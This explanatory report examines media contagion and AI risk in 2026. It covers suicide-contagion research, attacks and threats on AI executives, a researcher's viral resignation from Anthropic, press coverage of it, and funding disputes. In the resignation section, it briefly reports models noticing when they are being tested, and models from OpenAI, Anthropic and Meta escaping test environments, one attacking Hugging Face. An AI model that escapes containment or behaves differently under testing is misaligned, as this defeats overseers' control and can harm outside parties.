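The best evidence that news can lead people to imitate an act comes from research on suicide. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), a BMJ meta-analysis by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, combined the better-quality studies. In the weeks after news of a celebrity's suicide, suicides increased by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When reports mentioned the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%.

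Suicide is common enough that researchers can detect a rise in the number of deaths. About 4,000 people a month die by suicide in the United States, so a 13% increase would be about 520 more deaths. If the deaths were independent of each other, chance alone would rarely move the monthly total by more than about 125. Researchers can also repeat the test with many celebrities, in many countries, over several decades.

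A sad month or a recession might increase suicides in general, but it wouldn't explain the larger rise in the method reported in the newspaper. Changes in reporting provide some evidence too. The review *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* reports that suicides on Vienna's subway fell sharply after newspapers changed how they covered them in 1987, but cautions that this doesn't confirm the cause.

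*The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021), a broader review of 108 papers, found that the vast majority treated the link between media coverage of suicide and later suicides as causal. It also found that some stories seem to protect people, so less coverage isn't always better. Imitation seemed to depend partly on whether people shared the dead person's nationality, age and sex.

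This evidence is limited because researchers can't randomly assign celebrity deaths, and fans might react to the death itself regardless of how newspapers covered it. The harm also seems to come mainly from stories about celebrity suicides. In the BMJ analysis, each additional report about suicide in general was associated with only a 0.2% increase in suicides, and the confidence interval included no effect.

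Applying these findings to attacks on executives is a stretch, because most attackers must be willing to hurt a stranger and able to get past security to reach the target. But the suicide research makes imitation hard to dismiss, and it suggests that reporting details such as the method may do more harm than reporting only that the event happened.

### After the killing of an insurance executive

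The obvious precedent for an attack on a technology executive is the killing of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York in December 2024. It got enormous coverage, and some people celebrated it online. No study seems to have measured whether it led to further attacks on executives.

The Altman case has a direct link to Thompson's killing, though. The Week's *AI: The backlash turns violent* reports that the suspect had used the first name of the man accused of killing Thompson as a verb in a post about technology executives. So he knew about the killing and had connected it with people who run AI companies. This is stronger evidence than most claims of contagion have, but it doesn't establish that he would have stayed in Texas if Thompson had not been killed. He had joined PauseAI's server in about April 2024, months before Thompson's death, so his interest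 in the danger of AI came first. The killing could have suggested to him what to do about that danger, or he may have been repeating a popular and nasty joke.

Research on another killing shows why an increase in threats needn't be imitation. Threats and harassment rose sharply across the United States after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025, according to *Data Snapshot* (2025) by the Bridging Divides Initiative, a nonpartisan Princeton University group that tracks political violence. But many of the targets were teachers, journalists and others accused of criticising Kirk. Those responsible were apparently angry about the killing, whereas a copycat would have admired it. A model based only on dates would classify both retaliation and imitation as contagion.

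### The AI record

Some of the AI cases that journalists cite most often are clearly serious, but the cases don't all involve the same grievance, and in several the motive is unknown.

| Incident in 2026 | What reports describe | Why it is hard to count |
|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis, early April | Someone fired 13 rounds into a councilman's home and left a note against data centres | Police had given no details of a suspect or motive by mid-April |
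| San Francisco, 10 April | Firebombing of Altman's home | The suspect pleaded not guilty |
| San Francisco, 12 April | Gunfire near Altman's home | OpenAI said it was unrelated to him |
| San Francisco, 15 April | A man got into Anthropic's lobby and said an executive would be killed | He said he had come to warn someone; no arrest |
| Saline Township, Michigan, May | The treasurer resigned, citing death threats | She was a target of threats, not of an attack |
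| Washington, June | Police foiled a plot against an event at the White House | Data centres were only one of several grievances |

The Indianapolis shooting is the attack most likely to have influenced another, since it happened only days before the one on Altman. The councilman, Ron Gibson, had backed a plan for a data centre in his district. But prosecutors say the Altman suspect had been planning for weeks, so news from Indianapolis probably came too late to give him the idea. The grievances also seem to have been different, if the note is a fair guide to the gunman's motive.

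The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point noted that no court had established the allegations in either case, but thought they suggested that AI might be producing new kinds of grievance. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* said the incidents "do not prove the existence of a unified movement". Axios correctly wrote that there was "no clear trend of AI-related violence to date", but its only example of a possible copycat was the gunfire of 12 April, which it called a second attack on Altman's home.

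Local officials have faced more hostility than the short list of attacks suggests. In April the Washington Post reported, in the story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the Bridging Divides Initiative had found at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. That is a small number in a dataset that had more than 2,000 incidents of all kinds by February, according to a presentation by the Bridging Divides Initiative (2026).

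*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal article from July (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), reported a surge in threats and violent talk, along with "a serious attempt at harm". The reporters had seen records of several threats to Anthropic and OpenAI employees that San Francisco police had responded to. One man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly posted a threat against employees' children.

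The Journal carefully draws the most important distinction, between many threats and only one serious attempt at harm, presumably the attack on Altman's home. Its article opens with the man in Anthropic's lobby, who carried an envelope with the executive's name on it. Ellis and colleagues make clear that he said he needed to warn someone and that the encounter ended without violence. The guards had good reason to be alarmed, but a man who reports a threat, even an imaginary one, isn't necessarily making it.

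A week later, The Soufan Center (2026), which researches terrorism, wrote of "a spike in incidents" around data centres. Its examples included the Michigan resignation, the White House plot and an Extinction Rebellion protest at a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. The protest was about electricity use and the power of a few very rich people. The Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026) had already opened by presenting the White House plot as the latest sign that the anger was turning violent. If data centres were a minor item on the plotters' list, the plot counts as political violence but is weak evidence of a trend in violence over AI.

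### How little a few attacks can show

Suppose, for illustration, that serious attacks related to AI happen twice a year on average and that none influences another. The chance that a second attack will follow the first within two weeks by coincidence is about 7%. If the attacks are instead as contagious as Towers and colleagues estimated for mass killings with guns, that chance rises to about 24%.

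A second attack would therefore be a bit more than three times as likely with contagion as without it, so it would be weak evidence of contagion. The absence of a second attack would be even weaker evidence against contagion, since there is a 76% chance that nothing happens even with contagion. In April 2026, a reader doing this calculation would have reached opposite conclusions depending on whether the gunfire near Altman's home was aimed at it.

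Annual totals have the same weakness. With an average of two attacks a year, chance alone would produce four or more in about one year in seven. A newspaper could then accurately report that attacks had doubled, even though the underlying rate had not changed. In 2025, terrorism researchers argued over a report that found a historic shift in left-wing attacks based on a handful of incidents in half a year. Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, accused the report of "fatal analytic flaws".

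Threats provide more cases to count than attacks do, but whether a threat gets into a dataset depends on someone noticing it, reporting it and writing about it. All three become more likely after a famous attack. For example, a receptionist who used to delete abusive emails might start forwarding them to security. The company might then call the police about a message it would have ignored before the attack, and a reporter working on a story about threats might ask for the police records.

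Police may also start looking in new places. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media* (2026) reported in June that the city's police had been monitoring posts that criticised data centres. Their intelligence centre thought the criticism could be a sign of physical or cyber attacks to come. Officers who read more angry posts will find more threats, even if people are no angrier than before. They may also count posts that aren't threats. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* recommends looking for evidence of a specific target, scouting, the ability to carry out an attack and steps towards one, because hostile comments alone aren't evidence of a plan.

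News coverage directly affects some counts of threats. A 2022 dataset of threats to local officials, which the Bipartisan Policy Center (2022) presented in a poster, relied heavily on searches of a news archive. The researchers reviewed more than 10,000 articles and identified 400 events. They also observed that coverage of such threats had "increased dramatically" in recent years, so a rise in the count could reflect more coverage rather than more threats.

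Suppose officials get 100 threats every month. Newspapers normally report 5 of them, but report 15 in the month after a shocking attack. A dataset built from news articles would show threats tripling that month, even though the actual number hadn't changed. Someone who compared the dataset with the volume of coverage would find that both rose together, and could wrongly conclude that coverage had caused more threats.

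Counts for recent months are also too low at first, because researchers add some incidents late. Bridging Divides Initiative's *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2026) added more than 30 events in its update for March, but only 15 of them had happened that month, and the rest were earlier incidents. The motive was often unknown or didn't fit a category, so the count of six may leave out an unknown number of cases related to AI.

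There is still evidence that threats have risen. The Journal had police records, a Michigan official gave up her job, and The Soufan Center found threatening language in its own surveys of online posts. But threats in general have been rising too. Princeton SPIA (2026), the university's school of public affairs, reported in April that threats against American officials had spiked in 2025, a year that also saw high-profile assassinations. Some of the increase in threats over AI may simply reflect a worse political climate.

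Attackers may also change targets without growing in number. Terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage expects people with grievances to turn to local officials as executives improve their security, according to an earlier briefing by The Soufan Center. If he is right, a series of attacks on councillors might look like the spread of an idea when the real cause was better security for executives.

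Researchers could deal with some of these problems by getting several years of complete police and company logs, including threats that never made the news, and having people classify the threats without knowing the dates. They could then check whether threats over AI rose more after heavy coverage than threats over other subjects. A large disaster that pushed AI off the front pages would make the comparison more convincing, as in Jetter's work. The companies already have much of the information. Anthropic told the Journal that it tracks people of concern over time, but no company has published a log that would allow such a study.

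## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the spread of an alarming claim

It is hard to tell whether news of one attack leads to another, but the spread of a claim is easier to follow because social networks show how many views each post gets. On Tuesday 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and its rival OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". His announcement had 169 million views by the following Sunday, according to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

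Coxon published no documents and did not accuse anyone of specific wrongdoing. His claim wasn't new, since prominent scientists and AI executives had been warning of extinction since 2023, but it had never reached an audience like this.

### What he knew and what he predicted

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. His thread of seven posts is only about 340 words long, and it mixes what he had witnessed with what he expected. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends, the line that most outlets quoted. He was in a good position to report his colleagues' beliefs, but he didn't say how many colleagues he meant, and all of them could sincerely believe this and still be wrong.

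He gave more detail to the Wall Street Journal, whose report the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, and to Axios in an interview the next day (*Scoop*).

| What he said | Where | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Senior people at AI companies express fear in private | Thread | What he heard |
| Colleagues use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" | Wall Street Journal | What he heard |
| Models know when someone is testing them | Axios | Daily work with the models |
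| He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors | Axios | Four months at the company |
| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" | Thread | Forecast |
| Things could be out of control by the end of 2027 | Wall Street Journal | Forecast |

Readers needed to know that Coxon hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, because "gambling with our lives" sounds like an accusation of misconduct. He described a milder concern to Axios, that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners or skip steps in its oversight.

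### Five days of growth

The press helped the thread spread from the start. Coxon gave the Journal an exclusive before he posted, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, and he soon spoke to Wired, Time and Axios.

Colleagues replied within hours. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more worried. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), a story by the news agency AFP, was unusual in reporting that Hubinger thought the risk from current models was "low".

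On Wednesday afternoon, AP's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight". But X counts views, which can include several by the same person. Lichtenberg (2026) made a similar mistake in Fortune's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writing of "over 100 million accounts". The number of people who saw the post must be smaller, and X hasn't published it.

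The view count stood at 115 million when Axios published its interview and at 150 million on Thursday afternoon. About two thirds of Sunday's total therefore came before most of the commentary. Later coverage can't explain most of the views on X, but it did reach people who don't follow AI there. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wrote that a friend who covers arts for a local newsroom asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

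Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by Friday dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Their ideas included a select committee on AI and a compulsory "kill switch". The headline's "panic" describes some rank-and-file members, but Solender wrote that congressional leaders showed little urgency and that the House had only four working days left before the November election. A senior Democrat told him anonymously, "I think he's wrong". President Trump said he had no such worries about AI, according to *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg.

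Some of the apparent reaction to Coxon began before he posted. Senator Bernie Sanders told his followers that he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI, and several reports presented this as a response to Coxon. The Journal's first story said that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced one the week before. Sanders and the Journal disagree on whether the bill had been introduced, but if the Journal was even roughly right, Sanders was not acting because of Coxon.

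### How outlets treated him

The Journal separated what Coxon had seen from what he predicted. It quoted his forecast and reported that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest but thought no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. AFP included the same points. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) warned readers of The Next Web that Coxon's argument was "more specific than the summary suggests" and that he hadn't called either company's safety work fake.

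AP was cautious in a different way. Coxon had written about "the people building AI" without qualification, but Huamani wrote that "some" of them believed AI could threaten human life. Her wording was safer, since nobody had counted how many held that view, but readers couldn't tell that she had added the qualification. Coxon didn't answer AP's messages, so the story relied on his thread and on background, and it left out his proposals.

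Fortune republished an updated version of the AP story, Huamani (2026), *‘Gambling with our lives’*, with a headline about "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab". Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and spent the rest of the three years at OpenAI, as the first lines of AP's text should have made fairly clear. The headline also implies that the article describes things he saw, but it doesn't.

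The most useful new fact came from Axios, which reported that Anthropic employees have to stay six months before they own their shares outright, and that Coxon left two months short. This answers the suspicion that he was talking up Anthropic's value before its stock market listing. He still had a financial interest, because he held equity in OpenAI. Axios reported this too, but Forlini and Gizmodo repeated only the part about Anthropic. His warning would be an odd way to promote OpenAI, though, since he wrote that many people there had not "deeply internalized" the stakes.

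The rest of the Axios story was less careful. Its headline called him a "whistleblower", a word for someone who exposes wrongdoing, although he said in the interview that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety. The closing line described insiders who had seen advanced AI up close and were warning "that what they saw could end humanity". But he had described seeing models that notice when they are being tested, and his claim that AI could end humanity was a forecast.

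Gizmodo's "Doomlord" headline makes Coxon look ridiculous before readers learn what he said. The article is better, though it suggests reading his most famous line by a campfire with a flashlight under one's chin. It explains that his main point was about competition making AI uncontrollable. It also quotes his objection to the word "doomer", which the headline turns into something sillier. He called the word "kind of insane" because AI companies' chief executives say similar things in public.

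Forlini complained in Fortune that Coxon hadn't told people what to do. He "doesn't suggest any new legislation", she wrote, and his main call to action was aimed at other researchers. She quoted from three of his seven posts but not from the sixth, in which he said that agreements between American companies to pace development had become more realistic. He added that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. These proposals are brief and lack detail, but they do suggest what could be done, and a ban would presumably need a law.

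Coxon shared no emails, screenshots or examples of a leader ignoring a warning. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that he wasn't revealing anything secret about either company. The lack of such evidence is a good reason not to treat the thread as an exposé, but it is a weaker objection to a warning about the future, since screenshots can't show what a system that hasn't been built will do.

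In an editors' note in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought readers, particularly officials, should know about them anyway. Telling readers this is better than implying that a reporter has checked, but the note slightly overstates the difficulty. Nobody can validate a 10% chance of extinction, but a reporter can ask Hubinger how he arrived at that figure and what would change his mind.

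### From agreement to admission to threat

Hubinger's reply changed more in the retelling than Coxon's thread did. Hubinger gave a personal estimate and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

Stanciuc, who had been careful about Coxon, wrote that Hubinger's employer "is not on a path to finding one", leaving out the doubt in the original "not clearly". paddo's summary said Hubinger had put the chance of extinction above 10% "this decade", but he had written "within the next decade", so the summary shortened about ten years to three or four. An AI-generated summary on the Straits Times page said that Anthropic "admits that it lacks a clear plan", although it was describing one employee's post.

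The OECD's incident monitor also used news reports to log the resignation, under the title *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks*. According to the entry's AI-generated text, no harm had occurred, but the "expressed fears" indicated a plausible risk, so the event counted as a hazard. Under that rule, a scientist's publicly stated worry can count as a hazard, so the monitor's totals partly reflect publicity, as do threat counts drawn from news archives.

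Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, went much further, presenting Hubinger's and Marks's agreement with Coxon as a threat in the headline *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger expressed a fear of doing harm by accident, not an intention to do it, as Newport concedes in the article when he describes a weapon the company might not be able to avoid "accidentally deploying". He also wrote that the employees had "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but neither said this in the replies he quoted. Anthropic's chief executive had signed a July statement in favour of a way to slow AI development if necessary.

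Newport's underlying complaint was serious. If someone thinks his industry's work has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, it is fair to ask why he keeps doing it. Coxon raised the same question in his thread and answered that people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first. A reader can find that reasoning unconvincing, as Coxon did, without thinking that anyone has made a threat. It also seems unwise, after an attack on an AI executive's home, to tell a large readership that named engineers have threatened to kill billions.

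Newport's technical argument deserved more attention than his headline. He doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the immediate danger comes from a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and weak safeguards and run for days without supervision, and he wants companies to stop building them. One could support this concrete proposal without accepting Coxon's forecast. But he guessed that Hubinger was "likely referring to" these agents, when Hubinger had named superintelligence.

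### Why this post and not the earlier ones

Lichtenberg collected figures for earlier warnings. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 also drew less attention, though he is far more distinguished than Coxon, so seniority clearly doesn't explain the difference.

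Coxon told Wired that it was "basically a question of timing", pointing to the summer's escapes. OpenAI models had broken out of a secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reported that Anthropic and Meta models had also escaped from tests. Readers in September could connect talk of losing control with something that had happened. The dates fit this explanation well, since all of the earlier resignations came before those incidents.

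Lichtenberg put more weight on public anger about data centres. In one recent poll, 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing. But a majority was already opposed in February and March, around the time Sharma's resignation drew a far smaller audience. Many respondents were also worried about electricity bills, a different concern from extinction. Anger at the industry may have made people more willing to listen, but it is hard to see how it could have made the audience more than a hundred times larger.

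The colleagues' replies may also have helped the claim spread. A company can less easily dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled when its head of alignment research says he is right. The replies came early enough that they could have contributed to most of the post's views. But the spread may also have partly caused the replies, since people are more likely to comment on a post that those around them are already discussing.

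Lichtenberg's last explanation is an *availability cascade*, a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. This can happen to true claims as well as false ones, as Lichtenberg rightly stressed, so the size of a claim's audience is not evidence for or against it.

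Luck probably mattered too. In a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, more than 14,000 people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Some participants, divided into eight separate groups, could see what earlier participants had downloaded. The same song could become a hit in one group and do poorly in another, although the best songs rarely failed completely. Similarly, if Coxon could have posted his September thread several times under the same conditions, it might have reached 169 million views once and 5 million another time. Because he could post it only once, every difference between his post and Leike's looks like a cause of their different reach.

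### The social amplification of risk

Roger Kasperson and colleagues offered a general account of such episodes in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). They wanted to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause great public concern, while the public ignores others that experts consider serious. They use "amplification" for more than growth in an audience, since it also covers increases in how serious people think a risk is and in the consequences for society. The process has roughly five steps:

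1. Something sends a signal about a risk. It may be an accident or a scientific report, or in this case a resignation.
2. "Stations" receive the signal and pass it on. A station can be a scientist, a newsroom, a government agency or a group of friends. Each one selects part of the message and interprets it, as AP did when it added "some" and Newport did when he read a threat into a reply.
3. Features of the information affect the response. Kasperson and colleagues list its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. A researcher walking away from shares just before a huge stock market listing is dramatic and symbolic at once.
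4. People judge the signal using mental shortcuts, their values and the views of their own group. They may also take it as a sign of worse to come. The Hugging Face attack would have made Coxon's warning easier to read in that way.
5. People act, and their actions have further effects. Legislators propose bills, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. Those actions become new signals, as when Solender wrote about the reaction in Congress.

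A standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It caused no known immediate deaths, but it contributed to tighter rules and stronger opposition to nuclear power far from Pennsylvania. Kasperson and colleagues call the reverse process attenuation, and Sharma's warning in February may be an example of it.

The framework is useful as a checklist of places where a message can change, but much less useful for prediction. If Coxon's thread had gone unnoticed, one could have used the same five steps to explain that as attenuation. The anthropologist Steve Rayner raised a deeper problem in a commentary published alongside the paper. He objected that speaking of amplifying a signal assumes a true level of risk that society then distorts. Engineers can at least estimate radiation doses after a reactor accident, but there is no agreed estimate of the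 risk of extinction from AI, and some of the most alarmed people are the experts. No one can therefore say whether the public reaction to Coxon was too strong, about right or too weak.

### Moral and emotional words

William Brady and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, examined 563,312 Twitter messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate", separately from words that are only moral ("duty") or only emotional ("fear"). Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets. The messages spread more among people with similar politics than across the political divide.

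The moral accusation and fear in Coxon's thread are not enough to explain its reach. His post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's. If each moral-emotional word multiplies sharing by 1.2, it would take about 18 extra such words to produce that difference, because 1.2 to the 18th power is roughly 27. Coxon's first post has only 39 words, including neutral ones such as "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". Retweets and views aren't the same thing, but the gap is far too large for word choice to explain.

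The 20% figure is also in some doubt. In *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn (2021) tested how well counts of moral-emotional words predict sharing in several sets of messages. These counts did no better than a deliberately absurd alternative, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared. Brady and Jay Van Bavel later repeated the original analysis on new data and pooled the available studies, and still found a positive association, though a smaller one.

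The pooled result suggests the association is usually real, but Burton and colleagues' result is a reason not to treat it as causal, because messages with angry words differ from calm ones in many other ways, including topic and author. In a study of about 2.7 million posts, Steve Rathje, Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden (2021) found that words referring to the opposing political side predicted sharing much better than moral-emotional words did. Coxon's thread doesn't mention either political party, which may have helped him find sympathisers in both.

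### A test for when to report

If reporting enlarges a claim's audience, journalists have to decide when that is justified. Whitney Phillips proposed a test in *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), a guide for the research institute Data & Society that drew on interviews with dozens of journalists. She asks whether a story has reached a *tipping point*, meaning that it extends beyond the interests of the community where it started. Coverage before that point mainly gives the story attention it would not otherwise get. Reporting may be worthwhile once the story has passed it, but Phillips still wants journalists to consider whether a story adds something useful to public discussion and whom it might hurt.

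It isn't clear how the tipping point applies to Coxon. The public hadn't heard of him when he offered the Journal his exclusive, so a story about his resignation had not reached it, but the idea that AI might kill everyone had passed it three years earlier. A strict editor could have turned him down as a junior employee with a familiar opinion, but most editors would probably have decided, reasonably, that a resignation over safety at the company best known for safety was news.

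By Wednesday evening, the thread had more than 100 million views, and the test was little help in deciding whether to cover him. A newspaper that stayed silent would have barely reduced the claim's total audience, and would have left its own readers with the thread and other people's jokes about it.

Phillips wrote mainly about extremists, trolls and people who plant false stories. Journalists can usually recognise that material as hateful or false, and the public loses little when journalists ignore it. Ignoring a sincere warning, however, may do more harm than covering it. If Coxon is wrong, heavy coverage causes needless fear and perhaps some bad laws. If he is right, a press that waited for his claim to become popular would have used view counts to decide when to report an urgent danger. Phillips's questions about benefit and harm still apply, but to answer them an editor needs some idea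 of how likely the claim is to be true, which the tipping point doesn't measure.

Once a claim has spread widely, it is more useful to ask what each new article adds. The Axios interview added the shares and Coxon's admission that he had seen no compromise on safety. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, kept a condition that many headlines dropped, writing that AI could become extraordinarily dangerous *if* developers fail to solve basic safety problems. Stories that only repeated the thread alarmed readers without helping them judge the claim.

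Reporters could also have checked more than they did. Coxon's best-known claim is about what AI developers believe, which an outside pollster could find out by asking every researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, anonymously, for a probability and a date. The answers would show whether Coxon's "the people building AI" or AP's "some" was closer to the truth, and whether Marks was right that the senior staff are the most afraid, though not whether AI will kill anyone.

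## Who pays for and shapes coverage of AI risk

Within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, many people had moved from arguing about whether he was right to arguing about who was backing him. President Trump and his allies described the alarm about AI as a manufactured campaign. A watchdog group replied that people tied to the AI industry were spreading that claim. Each side could cite real payments, which made both accusations sound better supported than they were.

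### The accusation

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, made the charge long before Coxon resigned. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed "propaganda money" from Coefficient Giving for Americans' dislike of AI. He cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index has the same two figures, but it also shows high optimism in Indonesia and Thailand and low optimism in Canada and the Netherlands. That looks more like a regional difference than the effect of one foundation's grants.

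By mid-September 2026, Trump had taken up the theme, calling the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). The article also reported that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested a "psyop" (psychological operation) timed for the election. Ten days later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described a memo circulating in the White House, in which a Trump political adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline". The memo named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. Both Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that critics saw the attack on the movement as a distraction from growing public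 concern about AI.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) relied partly on guilt by association. It objected that the head of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had argued for open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government, but neither fact helps readers judge METR's tests.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) alleged that Coxon had belonged to "an organized ideological group" before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic, and that its members had helped him go public. Goertzel still thought Coxon's fears were heartfelt. If Goertzel is right about the history, reporters were wrong to portray Coxon as a programmer who suddenly became afraid of his own work. But Coxon would also have held his beliefs for years before they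 made him famous, so he was probably sincere.

On 24 September the news site Pirate Wires alleged that a PR firm representing many prominent safety advocates was booking Jacob Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation. The site cited unnamed sources in its announcement, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. One source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

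The allegation about Soares matters more, because it would mean that the firm knew about the resignation in advance. Using a PR firm is normal, and AI companies have their own PR departments. If Coxon lied about using one, readers have reason to trust him less on matters that only he can vouch for. But several Anthropic colleagues had already backed up his main claim. The conservative site RedState presented the allegation as proven. The headline *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026) used "receipts", slang for documentary proof, but the Pirate Wires announcement relied on what sources had said.

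A month later the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published a more detailed case. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged a "premeditated effort" that exploited OpenAI's July security failure, an open letter by 1,300 AI company employees, and Coxon's resignation. Wang's evidence included:

- Two members of Congress introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the failure, and Anthropic ranked first and second among their campaign contributors.
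- Two nonprofits helped to organise the employees' letter. One of their leaders had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and worked for a philanthropy that received $17.9 million from a fund set up by the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried.
- Another leader had given money to a political committee that gets most of its funds from a group financed mainly by Anthropic.

These links show that people who want AI slowed down know each other, share donors and were ready to act when something went wrong, which is ordinary for a political movement. Premeditation is an inference, and nothing in the links suggests that any donor caused OpenAI's agents to escape. The contributor rankings are also less damning than they sound, because such lists count donations by a company's employees along with any from its political committee. The second leader's career doesn't fit the pattern either, since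 it included work at the Roots of Progress Institute, which exists to promote enthusiasm for technology.

### The counter-accusation

On 25 September, Johnston (2026) directed the same charge at critics of AI safety advocates in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts attacking the advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR. All nine spiked right after Coxon resigned.

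Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups with industry backing. Johnston concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He conceded that safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny too, and that some prolific critics had no known ties to the industry.

His data show who was talking but not that anyone organised them. A spontaneous reaction to a post as popular as Coxon's would produce the same spike. He also chose the accounts because they were pushing the story, so it isn't surprising that they all pushed it at once. To show coordination, he would need evidence of instructions, payments or shared drafts. Wang has the same problem, since both establish who is connected to whom and then infer a plan.

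Neither writer is neutral. Johnston runs The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for tighter scrutiny of AI companies and publishes Model Republic, where his article appeared. The Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel co-founded the Stanford Review as a student, and the founder of Pirate Wires has worked for Thiel's venture capital firm. If it is fair to discount a nonprofit because its director once gave a talk to effective altruists, the same applies to these outlets, and readers would have very few sources left to trust.

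The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accused Humans First, a conservative group that wants AI regulation, of being a fake grassroots movement. Jordan Schachtel, who writes The Dossier, is also senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, an advocacy group linked to Sacks. His accusation has some basis, since the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* also describes effective altruists' role in starting Humans First. But more than 60 Trump loyalists signed a letter from the group calling for government approval of the most powerful models before release. They included Steve Bannon, whose support is presumably sincere, whoever paid the organisers.

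### Philanthropists who pay for reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career journalists to work in newsrooms including Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and NBC News. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI complained privately to NBC in late 2025 about one of these journalists, who had reported that the company was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. The journalist's article mentioned the Future of Life Institute, which helps to fund Tarbell. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

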